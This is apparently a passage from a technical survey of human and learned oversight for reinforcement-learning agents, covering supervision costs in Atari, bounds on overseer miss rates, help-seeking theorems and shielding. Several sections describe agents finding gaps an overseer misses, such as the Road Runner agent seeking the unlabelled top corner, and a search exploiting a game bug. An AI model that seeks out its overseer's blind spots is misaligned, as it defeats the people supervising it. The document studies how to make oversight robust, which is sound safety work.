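Agents have become much more data-efficient since 2017, which shortens the period when a human must supervise. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained an agent on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 actions per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, the middle half of its results averaged 0.96. An earlier agent, BBF, scored 0.84 on the same test. The new agent used about eight times as much computing time, but that may be worthwhile where human time is scarcer.

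According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), 100,000 actions correspond to 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play. A trainer who spent 0.8 seconds on each action could judge all of them in 22 hours. For games like these, a human could therefore watch all of training, and the scheme would not need a learned overseer until training ended.

However, the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Faster learning can also make labels scarcer, Saunders and colleagues point out, because the agent learns to avoid catastrophes sooner. If an agent learned this after 1,000 frames instead of 200,000, the trainer would see only about six catastrophes at Pong's early rate.

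Montezuma's Revenge still takes far more play. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) built an agent that discovers reusable skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and chooses among them. After 200 million frames, its median score over five runs was 5,108, compared with 4,753 for a human. They limited each episode to 108,000 frames, so 200 million frames is at least 1,850 episodes. We can't tell from the score how many rooms the agent visited, and passing the first level requires only 15 of the 24 rooms.

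*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) measured room coverage directly for Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of visited situations and returns to them to explore further, and for a variant that favours unvisited areas surrounded by visited ones. Both methods reached all 24 rooms of the first level in about 60% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. The other runs ended at 60 million frames without reaching every room.

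These methods explore quickly partly because they can restore a saved state of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also restore saved states in a search of 400 million frames per run. When the player loses a life, the search abandons that branch and continues from a surviving one. A robot that falls off a real ledge can't be restored to the moment before, and Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that returning to arbitrary earlier states is often impractical on physical systems.

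The table recomputes the human time for each case, assuming that someone watches the whole run around the clock.

| Training or search run | Frames | At 0.1 s per frame | At 0.8 s per frame | At 0.8 s per four-frame action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2017 estimate | 100 million | 116 days | 2.5 years | 231 days |
| Carlson, all 24 rooms, successful Go-Explore runs | 42 million | 49 days | 1.1 years | 97 days |
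| Lintunen and Machado, about human score | 200 million | 231 days | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Mhammedi and Cohan, search only | 400 million | 1.3 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues, each of 26 easier games | 400,000 | 11 hours | 3.7 days | 22 hours |

For the easier games, human labour is no longer a serious obstacle. For Montezuma's Revenge, the best figure is a little under half the 2017 estimate, and it depends on restoring saved states and counting only successful runs. Actual supervision might be faster, because an agent that a human keeps from falling would survive longer and might reach new rooms sooner, but none of these experiments tested that.

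### When later levels hold new dangers

Saunders and colleagues write that the labour would increase by orders of magnitude if the human had to watch until the agent reached Level 2 of Road Runner. The amount would still be finite, but nobody could calculate it from labels collected on Level 1.

In one hypothetical game, red doors are safe on Level 1 but deadly on Level 2. In another, they are safe on both levels. As long as the agent stays on Level 1, both games produce the same pictures and the same labels, so no number of episodes there can show the trainer which game the agent is in. The same training procedure will therefore produce the same overseer for both. If that overseer lets the agent through a red door on Level 2, it misses a catastrophe in the first game, and if it blocks the door, it raises a false alarm in the second.

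While the agent remains on Level 1, *ρ* in the labour formula is not finite for the deadly door, because no number of observations will include an example of it. Similarly, under the rule of three, thirty thousand failure-free episodes on Level 1 can put an upper bound on the failure rate for further Level 1 episodes but provide no evidence about Level 2.

Researchers can give a finite number when they know something beyond the labels, such as a complete map. Suppose they could start the agent in each of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and each room's dangers were as easy to learn as Pong's forbidden zone. Labelling would then take 24 × 4.4 hours, or about 106 hours, which is roughly 480 episodes of Pong's length. Most of the original estimate of a year or more is therefore time spent waiting for the agent to find the rooms.

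Even a complete map may leave out some dangers. Researchers had tested exploration on Montezuma's Revenge for about a decade when Mhammedi and Cohan had to add a special rule to stop their search from exploiting a newly discovered bug. A list of rooms and ledges would not have included the bug.

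## What can be proved about situations outside the training data

A proof can cover untested situations, but it has to assume some link between them and the training data. Without one, a system that never failed on Level 1 of a game could still fail any number of times on Level 2. The available theorems assume different links, and the useful ones also assume that a human remains available after training.

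### Familiar dangers in new proportions

The simplest result covers changes in how often each kind of catastrophic attempt occurs. Suppose an overseer has stopped learning, and each kind makes up at most *w* times as large a share of all attempts in use as it did in training. The overseer's miss rate in use is then at most *w* times its miss rate in training.

To see why, let *P*(*x*) be the share of attempts of kind *x* in training, *Q*(*x*) their share in use, and *m*(*x*) the fraction of them that the overseer misses. Since *Q*(*x*) ≤ *w* × *P*(*x*) for every kind,

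Σ *Q*(*x*) *m*(*x*) ≤ *w* × Σ *P*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

The left side is the miss rate in use, and the sum on the right is the miss rate in training. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a game like Road Runner.

| Where the bird meets the Coyote | Share of attempts in training | Share of attempts in use | Fraction the overseer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Edge of the screen | 9% | 40% | 1% |
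| Top corner | 1% | 10% | 11% |

The miss rate in training is 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 11% = 0.2%. Attempts in the corner have become ten times as common, which is the largest increase, so *w* is 10. The miss rate in use therefore can't exceed 10 × 0.2% = 2%, and it is actually 1.5%.

If the agent then learns that dying in the corner earns reward, 90% of its attempts might happen there. That raises *w* to 90 and the limit to 18%. The inequality still holds, but nobody could have known *w* before the agent changed its behaviour. An agent that seeks reward also tends to make more of the attempts that the overseer misses, which brings the true miss rate closer to the limit.

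If the training data contains no attempts in the corner, *P*(*x*) is zero there and no finite *w* exists. The overseer could have a perfect record in training and still miss every attempt in the corner.

Even if *w* is finite, the researchers can only limit the miss rate in new situations to *w* times their upper bound on the training miss rate. If an overseer has blocked 360 attempts in a row, that upper bound is about 0.8%, by the rule of three. With a *w* of 10, the upper bound for new situations is about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the right verdict on each situation stays the same, which is false if red doors are safe on Level 1 and deadly on Level 2.

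### How errors compound

The calculation above takes the new frequencies as given, but a program that imitates someone partly determines which situations it will meet. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for programs that learn a task by copying an expert's actions. A small error can put the program in a situation the expert never met, and because it has no examples to copy there, it is more likely to err again.

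Suppose the program errs with probability *ε* per step in the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts *T* steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the program would make *Tε* of them on average. But if one error can cause the program to keep making mistakes for the rest of the task, each of the *T* steps has a chance *ε* of starting a run of up to *T* mistakes. The average total can therefore reach the order of *T*²*ε*.

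Some tasks really are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction, so one mistake leads to the next. The expected number of mistakes is

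*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4*ε*) + 1/2

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes. Without compounding it would be 0.1.

A learned overseer copies a human's verdicts and doesn't choose the agent's moves, but its errors can compound too. In Pong, the human always blocked the paddle well above the forbidden zone, so a missed block would have let the paddle reach a height with no labels. Compounding hardly matters when a single action causes the catastrophe, because the first miss does the harm. It matters more for dangers that build up, such as a car drifting out of its lane. If the overseer misses the start of the drift, the next few steps are less like its training data, and it may keep failing to intervene while the drift could still be corrected.

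### Collecting labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the expert's actions.
2. The program performs the task itself and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken.
4. The program trains again on all the labels so far, and the cycle returns to step 2.

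In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor program wastes time in states that a better one would never visit. Over the rounds, the dataset comes to include the states that the program's mistakes lead to.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds (a number roughly proportional to *uT*), at least one of the trained programs has a total cost of at most

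expert's cost + *uTε* + a constant

Here *ε* is the average error of the best single policy across all rounds, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If a mistake can't be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, which returns the bound to *T*²*ε* and removes DAgger's theoretical advantage. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) makes the related criticism that DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, though a small steering error at the edge of a cliff does far more harm than the same error elsewhere.

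DAgger also lets the program make mistakes before the expert labels them. This was harmless in Ross and colleagues' tests, which included a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In the Atari scheme, the human also labels the agent's own states and blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, but the labeling and blocking stop when the human leaves.

### A model where one mistake can be final

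Most learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption.

In this model, the agent receives an input *xₜ* at each step *t* and either picks an action *yₜ* or queries a mentor. If it queries, it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The payoff *μₜ*(*xₜ*, *yₜ*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore the product of the payoffs over all *T* steps.

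The product is much less forgiving than an average, because even tiny risks add up over a long run.

Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's on the same inputs:

*R* = ∏ *μₜ*(*xₜ*, mentor's action) − ∏ *μₜ*(*xₜ*, *yₜ*)

The goal is for total regret to approach zero as *T* grows. The share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor should also approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

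The agent can learn about inputs it has not asked about only if inputs are connected in some way. Plaut and colleagues use a condition they call local generalization. If the agent takes the mentor's action for *x′* and uses it on a different input *x*, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action for *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*. The constant *L* limits how quickly the payoff difference can grow with distance.

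An overseer fits this model, with the human as the mentor, if its input is a state and a proposed action and its output is either "allow" or "block".

### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization alone is too weak to guarantee safety. In Theorem 4.1, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries its mentor approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

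For any such agent, the proof constructs a world in which the agent fails. Let *g* be the largest number of queries the agent makes in *T* steps, and let the inputs be random points between 0 and 1.

1. Divide the interval into *f* equal sections, where *f* is about √(*gT*). For large *T*, this is far more than the number of queries but far less than the number of steps.
2. Toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls steadily to 1 − *L*/(2*f*) at the midpoint.
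3. Both actions have a payoff of 1 at every edge, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore reveals nothing about the coin toss in another.
4. The agent can query in at most *g* of the *f* sections, a share that approaches zero. Everywhere else it has to guess, and on average its guesses are wrong half the time.
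5. About half the inputs in each section fall in its middle half, where the wrong action carries a risk of at least *L*/(4*f*). A fixed fraction of all *T* steps therefore carries at least this risk. The chance of surviving them all is at most about exp(−*cLT*/*f*) for some constant *c*, and since *T*/*f* grows without limit, it approaches zero.

Suppose *T* is a million, *g* is 100 and *L* is 1. There are then 10,000 sections, and the queries reach at most 1% of them. If the agent guesses wrong on half of the remaining steps, it takes about 495,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though no single action has a risk above 1 in 20,000.

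The number of sections must be chosen carefully. With a million sections instead of 10,000, each mistake would reduce the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

This world has no distribution shift, because all the inputs come from the same uniform distribution. The result holds even if the agent knows every input in advance. The agent fails because the world contains too many separate facts to learn from the number of questions it asks.

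The theorem has two limitations. First, the number of sections grows with *T*, so the proof uses a more complex world for each longer run and doesn't show that every agent fails in one world with a fixed number of dangers. Second, the theorem requires both answers to be dangerous somewhere. If blocking is always safe, as it was in Pong but not in Road Runner, an overseer can avoid every catastrophe by blocking everything, although the agent would then learn nothing.

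An overseer makes no more queries after its human leaves, so its query rate approaches zero as the run gets longer. Without further assumptions about the world, no training method can guarantee that such an overseer will prevent serious failures in new situations.

### When occasional questions are enough

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity.

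The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules that block everything inside one interval and allow everything outside it can produce every combination for two points. They can't for three, because no interval contains the outer two points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. In the world used to prove Theorem 4.1, the mentor's answer can differ from section to section, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

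The Littlestone dimension is stricter. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can force the best possible learner to make by picking the inputs one at a time. Even the class of rules with a single cut-off point has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep picking inputs closer to the cut-off.

The positive result holds for inputs in any order, however unusual, if the mentor's class has a finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *σ*-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/*σ* times as probable as under a uniform distribution. Smoothness limits how unusual the inputs can be, and is the same kind of condition as the limit on frequencies for a fixed overseer, with *w* = 1/*σ*.

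The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the mentor's class, and gives them all equal weight.
2. At each step, it queries the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a query, it lowers the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor.
3. On other steps, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
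4. It searches its stored examples for the nearest input on which the mentor took that same action.
5. If even the nearest one is further away than a set distance, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the example.
6. If there is one close enough, it takes the proposed action.

An overseer that used this algorithm would allow an action only if the human had allowed a similar one.

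Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the risk each mistake adds. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action on some input within the set distance, so by local generalization the added risk is at most *L* times that distance. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times this amount. A shorter distance reduces the risk per mistake but increases the number of queries, so Plaut and colleagues choose the distance based on the length of the run.

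### How weak the bounds become

Let *d* be the VC or Littlestone dimension, and let *n* be the number of dimensions of the input, meaning how many numbers describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, Plaut and colleagues prove these upper limits on the expected values:

- Regret: (*dL*/*σ*) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*
- Queries: *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ((*d*/*σ*) × log *T* + *D*ⁿ)

*D* is the greatest distance between any two inputs. As *T* grows, the regret and the share of steps with a query both approach zero, so the agent meets both goals in the long run. The table shows the limits after a million steps, with *d*, *L* and *σ* set to 1 and the *D*ⁿ term left out.

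| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, power of *T* only | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Regret, including log *T* | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Queries, power of *T* only | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Queries, including log *T* | 1.4 million | 9.9 million |

Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and an agent can't make more than a million queries in a million steps. With the logarithm included, only the regret limit in one dimension is below these maximums, so the other limits rule nothing out. Even without the logarithm, the limits would allow an agent with ten-dimensional inputs to query on 72% of steps and still be 52 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe.

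The limits on regret and queries improve very slowly as runs get longer. In ten dimensions, the factor in the regret limit that is a power of *T* takes 10⁴² steps to fall to 0.01, and the query limit takes 10⁸⁴ steps to fall to 1% of steps.

In these limits, *n* can be the size of any description of the situation that satisfies local generalization. Using every number in a colour frame from the Atari experiments would make *n* 25,200 and the limits meaningless, but for Pong's forbidden zone the height of the paddle might be enough. Nobody knows how short such a description can be in more complicated tasks. These are also upper limits for the worst case, so the algorithm could do much better in practice.

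### The cost of a mistake has to be limited

Under the local generalization assumption, a mistake close to a known example carries little risk. Plaut and colleagues show that the positive result fails without this assumption or a substitute, even when the class of mentors is very simple and the inputs are uniformly random.

The proof again divides the interval between 0 and 1 into sections. This time the mentor takes action 1 in a single secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any disagreement with the mentor is immediately fatal. With a million steps, 100 queries and about 10,000 sections, the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding the secret section by asking, but about 100 inputs will fall in it. If the agent never takes action 1 on its own, it will make a fatal error on one of those inputs. If it tries action 1 in a section it has not asked about, that section is almost certainly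 the wrong one, and the error is also fatal.

This class of mentors has a VC dimension of only 2, so the danger is easy to describe. The agent still fails because a small, isolated danger is hard to find with few questions, and missing it is fatal.

In the Atari games, an action either puts the paddle in the forbidden zone or doesn't, so a tiny change in the paddle's height can turn a safe move into a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually has about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

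That reply is logically sound, but a description that separates the two spots must already reflect where the danger begins. For a danger that nobody has seen yet, it is unclear where this information would come from. The agent doesn't need to know the whole description, but it needs a reliable way to measure how far a new situation is from the stored ones.

### Environments where mistakes cannot be undone

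The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent encounters, which can hide an early mistake. If the agent has accelerated a car until a crash is unavoidable, the mentor would crash from that position too, so the agent has no regret at that step. Its regret reflects the mistake only if the payoff for accelerating includes the later crash.

The 2025 paper closes this gap by letting the agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow separate paths. The environment never resets, some states may be impossible to leave, and the agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

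Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent without help can't tell them apart, and it can't go back after trying one. Some earlier definitions of regret measure only how well the agent does from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly from then on. Under the new definition, an agent in Hell falls further behind the mentor at every step.

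The proof converts one kind of algorithm into another in three stages:

1. Start with an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct answer at every step. Plaut and colleagues turn it into one that sees the answer only on a random sample of steps.
2. Add the distance test, so that the agent follows the ordinary algorithm in familiar states and queries the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The result is an algorithm that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
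3. Show that any algorithm with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its shortfall over the whole run is at most *T* + 1 times its limit on added risk.

The third stage works because an agent that rarely makes an important mistake tends to stay in the same kinds of states as the mentor. This stage requires a version of local generalization for the environment, under which using the mentor's advice from a similar state leads to similar next states.

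The limits on lost reward and on queries both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For a million steps, omitting logarithms and constants, the query limit is about 32,000 in one dimension (*n* = 1) and 534,000 in ten (*n* = 10). These query limits are lower than in the 2024 paper, but the limits on added risk are slightly weaker, at 0.03 and 0.53.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a known class of policies, full observation of the state and perfect measurement of distances. They compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem. The smooth version also fits most video games poorly. If an action leads to exactly one next screen, the distribution of next states is as concentrated as possible, so *σ* is tiny and the limit is huge. The Littlestone version avoids this, but it needs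 a much simpler class of mentors.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that doesn't need to measure distances between situations. It keeps a list of possible models of the human demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it considers only the models with enough weight relative to those ranked above them. A parameter *α* sets this threshold, and a smaller *α* keeps more models.

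The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Here is an invented example with three models of a human driver.

| | Brake | Steer left | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
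| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the models agree, the imitator acts alone. If they disagree completely, it always asks.

Suppose the true model of the human is among those the imitator is considering. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, so it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the human would. Including the cases where it queries the human and the human picks the action, the total probability is at most twice the human's own. So if the human would never allow an action, the imitator never allows it either, however unfamiliar the situation.

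Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays under consideration forever with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*, where *w* is now the model's prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.5 and *α* is 0.005, the chance of the true model ever being dropped is at most 1%. This limit does not get worse with more dimensions or a longer run, unlike the limits in Plaut and colleagues' theorems.

The price is in queries. Cohen and colleagues show that the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all steps, have an expected total of at most

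*A* × *α*⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12)

where *A* is the number of actions. The query probability must therefore approach zero eventually. But with two actions and the same *α* and *w*, the total can reach 960 million. A step with a query probability of one half contributes only one eighth, so the theorem allows about 7.7 billion such steps.

A toy experiment went far better than this. The imitator had to copy a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million models to consider. A client would leave if the choices clearly did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run, or 1.5% of steps, and no client left. The theorem's limit for this experiment is above 10⁴², so the algorithm can work well even when the limit is too large to be useful. However, the experiment favoured the imitator because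 the true model was deliberately included among those it considered.

The guarantee is weaker for catastrophes that develop over many steps and that the human has a small chance of causing. Cohen and colleagues prove that events unlikely under the human stay unlikely under the imitator. But with the same numbers and a run of only 100 steps, their upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator is below 1 only if its probability under the human is less than about 10⁻⁹²³⁰.

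The main assumption is that the true model of the human is on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person in some way. Choosing *α* also requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight, and the paper offers no general guidance on making one. In principle the list could include every computable policy, but Plaut and colleagues object that such Bayesian calculations become intractable in complex environments.

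### How the theorems fit the Atari scheme

The theorems allow for an agent that learns to get around its overseer. In the Littlestone version of Plaut and colleagues' result, an opponent may choose each new input based on everything that has happened so far. A reinforcement-learning agent that searches for unblocked actions is one such opponent. Cohen and colleagues likewise assume almost nothing about the environment. The Road Runner agent's slow discovery of the top corner would not break either guarantee.

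The guarantees in the positive theorems no longer hold once the human leaves. The theorems assume that the human is always available, and the number of queries may keep growing forever even as they become rarer. In the Atari games, the human left for good after the supervised phase. When the bird first reached an unfamiliar corner, the Atari overseer had to decide alone, whereas an overseer built on these theorems would stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues argue that separating training from use in this way assumes that no large shift can occur.

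Keeping the human on call would bring the scheme closer to what the theorems assume, but the human would have to answer each query before the action took effect. The supervised phase would still be useful. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve their limits considerably, and Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with consecutive demonstrations, which would usually raise the weight of the true model.

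Even then, Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, whatever that is. An agent exactly as likely as its mentor to cause a catastrophe has no regret. If the human always mistakes kneeling people for boxes, driving into them counts as correct under the theorems. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

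Their mentor also follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current input. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the people supervising a robot arm seemed to react to how the last several steps had gone. To account for this, the input would have to include the recent past, which adds dimensions and weakens the limits. Cohen and colleagues' models can depend on the whole history and behave randomly. This suits real people better, as long as one of the models on the list matches the person exactly.

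## Overseers that compute consequences instead of copying a human

The theorems about asking for help guarantee at most that an agent will be about as safe as its human mentor. A shield computes the consequences of actions instead of copying a human. Its designers write a safety property, a rule that marks every state as safe or unsafe, and supply a model or simulator of the environment. Before an action takes effect, the shield works out where it could lead over a fixed number of steps, called the look-ahead, and blocks it if a violation would follow. Nobody has to label examples of catastrophes. A situation new to the agent is no harder for the shield than a familiar one, as long as the model covers it.

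### A three-step example

This small grid adapts an example from Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Robot | Conveyor belt | Conveyor belt | Acid |
| Bottom row | Floor | Floor | Floor | Goal |

The robot can move right, move down or stay where it is. On the belt it has no control, and each step carries it one square to the right. The safety property is that the robot is never in the acid. Suppose the agent proposes "right" and the shield looks three steps ahead:

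1. The robot steps onto the belt in column 2.
2. Whatever the robot does next, the belt carries it to column 3.
3. The belt drops it into the acid.

Every three-step path that begins with "right" ends in the acid, so the shield blocks the move. The agent's second choice is "down". The shield allows it because one safe path is enough, and the robot could stay put for the remaining two steps.

A shield that looked only two steps ahead would have allowed "right", because the robot would still be on the belt after those two steps. One step later, the shield would detect that every action led to the acid.

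In this grid, each action has only one result. On a slippery floor, the shield would have to check every square the robot might slide to, or keep the probability of a violation below a limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach in a grid with lava, using software that generates the model and computes the risk of each action. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent caused only a few violations, while an unshielded agent kept causing them throughout training.

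### Checking every game an Atari agent can play

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari emulator as its simulator. The agent plays inside this same program, so the emulator's predictions are exact.

They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are modest, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault, while others require near-perfect play, such as always scoring a strike in Bowling. For each property, a program labels states as safe or unsafe based on the number of lives, the score or the pixels on the screen. The programs that use pixels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

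Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven agents, each trained with one of five learning algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). They created 30 starting states by letting the game run for different lengths of time before the agent took over. Because the agents and the games were deterministic, each starting state led to only one possible game, so playing each one out covered everything that could happen from those starts.

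An agent counted as satisfying a property only if it never violated that property in 30 games. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by all seven agents, and only 4 were satisfied by all seven. An agent has to satisfy three of those 4 to reach even a tenth of a human's score. In Assault, every agent let its gun overheat, although not firing would always have prevented this.

The result shows that high-scoring agents can reliably break simple rules that their reward doesn't enforce. It is not evidence against any kind of overseer, because nobody had trained these agents to satisfy the properties.

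### What the look-ahead fixed and what it left

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that ran the emulator forward before each action. It first checked whether the agent's own plan was safe, and searched for alternatives only if that plan was unsafe. The search can take a lot of computation, because with 18 possible actions there are up to 5,832 paths of three steps, 1.9 million of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten.

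Looking ahead three steps was enough to fix all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple, as well as some harder ones that the agents had already satisfied in most games. In the detailed results, which use a look-ahead of five steps, the DQN and IQN agents satisfied every property that requires only short-term foresight.

Many other violations remained. For the DQN agent, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every game both with and without the shield, as did 21 for the IQN agent. In Bowling, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, and the search could not feasibly look that far ahead.

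Whenever a path of *H* steps without a violation exists, the shield is guaranteed to pick an action that starts such a path. This does not rule out violations, because the action may lead to a state from which every path of *H* steps contains a violation, as it did in the grid with a look-ahead of two. In such a state, the shield lets the agent's own choice through.

The guarantee within the look-ahead depends on an exact simulator that the shield can rewind and a labelling program that recognises every unsafe state. The emulator meets the first condition only if actions are deterministic. Researchers often make it repeat the previous action at random, typically with a 25% chance per frame, to imitate imperfect human timing. The 30 games do not include play with these random repeats.

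Where these conditions hold, a shield avoids the learned overseer's failure in the top corner of Road Runner. An emulator computes the Coyote's movements there exactly as it does elsewhere, so the agent would not find the same gap in oversight.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

Most environments do not come with an emulator. Goodall and Belardinelli used a world model instead, a neural network that learns from the agent's experience to predict what will happen next. Their shield makes each decision as follows:

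1. It generates 512 possible futures in which the agent follows its current policy.
2. It estimates how many of them stay free of violations for 30 steps. The world model runs for only 15 steps, because its errors accumulate, and a second network called a safety critic estimates the danger after that.
3. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the action goes through. Otherwise, a backup policy that has learned only to avoid violations chooses the action.

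The aim is to keep the risk of a violation over the next 30 steps, or about two seconds of play, below 10%. The shield demands 99% instead of 90% to allow for sampling error. If the world model were perfect, the chance that an estimate from *m* futures is wrong by more than *ε* would be at most

2 × exp(−2*mε*²)

With 512 futures and *ε* = 0.09, this is 0.05%, so the estimate would be reliable. But a 10% risk every two seconds is far too high for an outcome that is unacceptable even once.

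The table combines results from two papers by the same two researchers. This paper used a world model called DreamerV2, and the longer *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used DreamerV3. Each number comes from a single training run of 40 million frames.

| Game (world model) | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
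| Assault (DreamerV2) | 11,726 | 8,579 | 27% |
| Seaquest (DreamerV2) | 15,697 | 4,889 | 69% |
| Assault (DreamerV3) | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk (DreamerV3) | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro (DreamerV3) | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master (DreamerV3) | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest (DreamerV3) | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shield reduced violations in every game but never came close to eliminating them. Even in Kung-Fu Master, the agent caused one about every 900 actions. In Enduro, a Rainbow agent with no shield caused only 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent. The shield may fall short partly because the world model, the critic and the backup policy start untrained, so they offer little protection early on.

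### Distribution shift returns through the model

In the longer paper, Goodall and Belardinelli extend their bound to a learned model. They assume that in every state, the model's probabilities for what happens next differ from the true ones by at most *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of look-ahead steps. With *ε* = 0.09 and *n* = 30, this limit is 0.003. The bound on sampling error is also weaker. With 512 sampled futures, it guarantees only that the chance of the estimate being wrong by more than 0.09 is at most 25%.

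"Every state" includes those the agent has never visited. A network that has learned only from Level 1 of a game may predict Level 2 badly, and the shield will then approve dangerous actions there. Like the learned overseer, the world model has to generalise to new situations, but it predicts how the environment works rather than what a human would decide. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the model may need to be accurate only in states that matter for safety. But it may have the least data on these states, because a good shield keeps the agent away from them.

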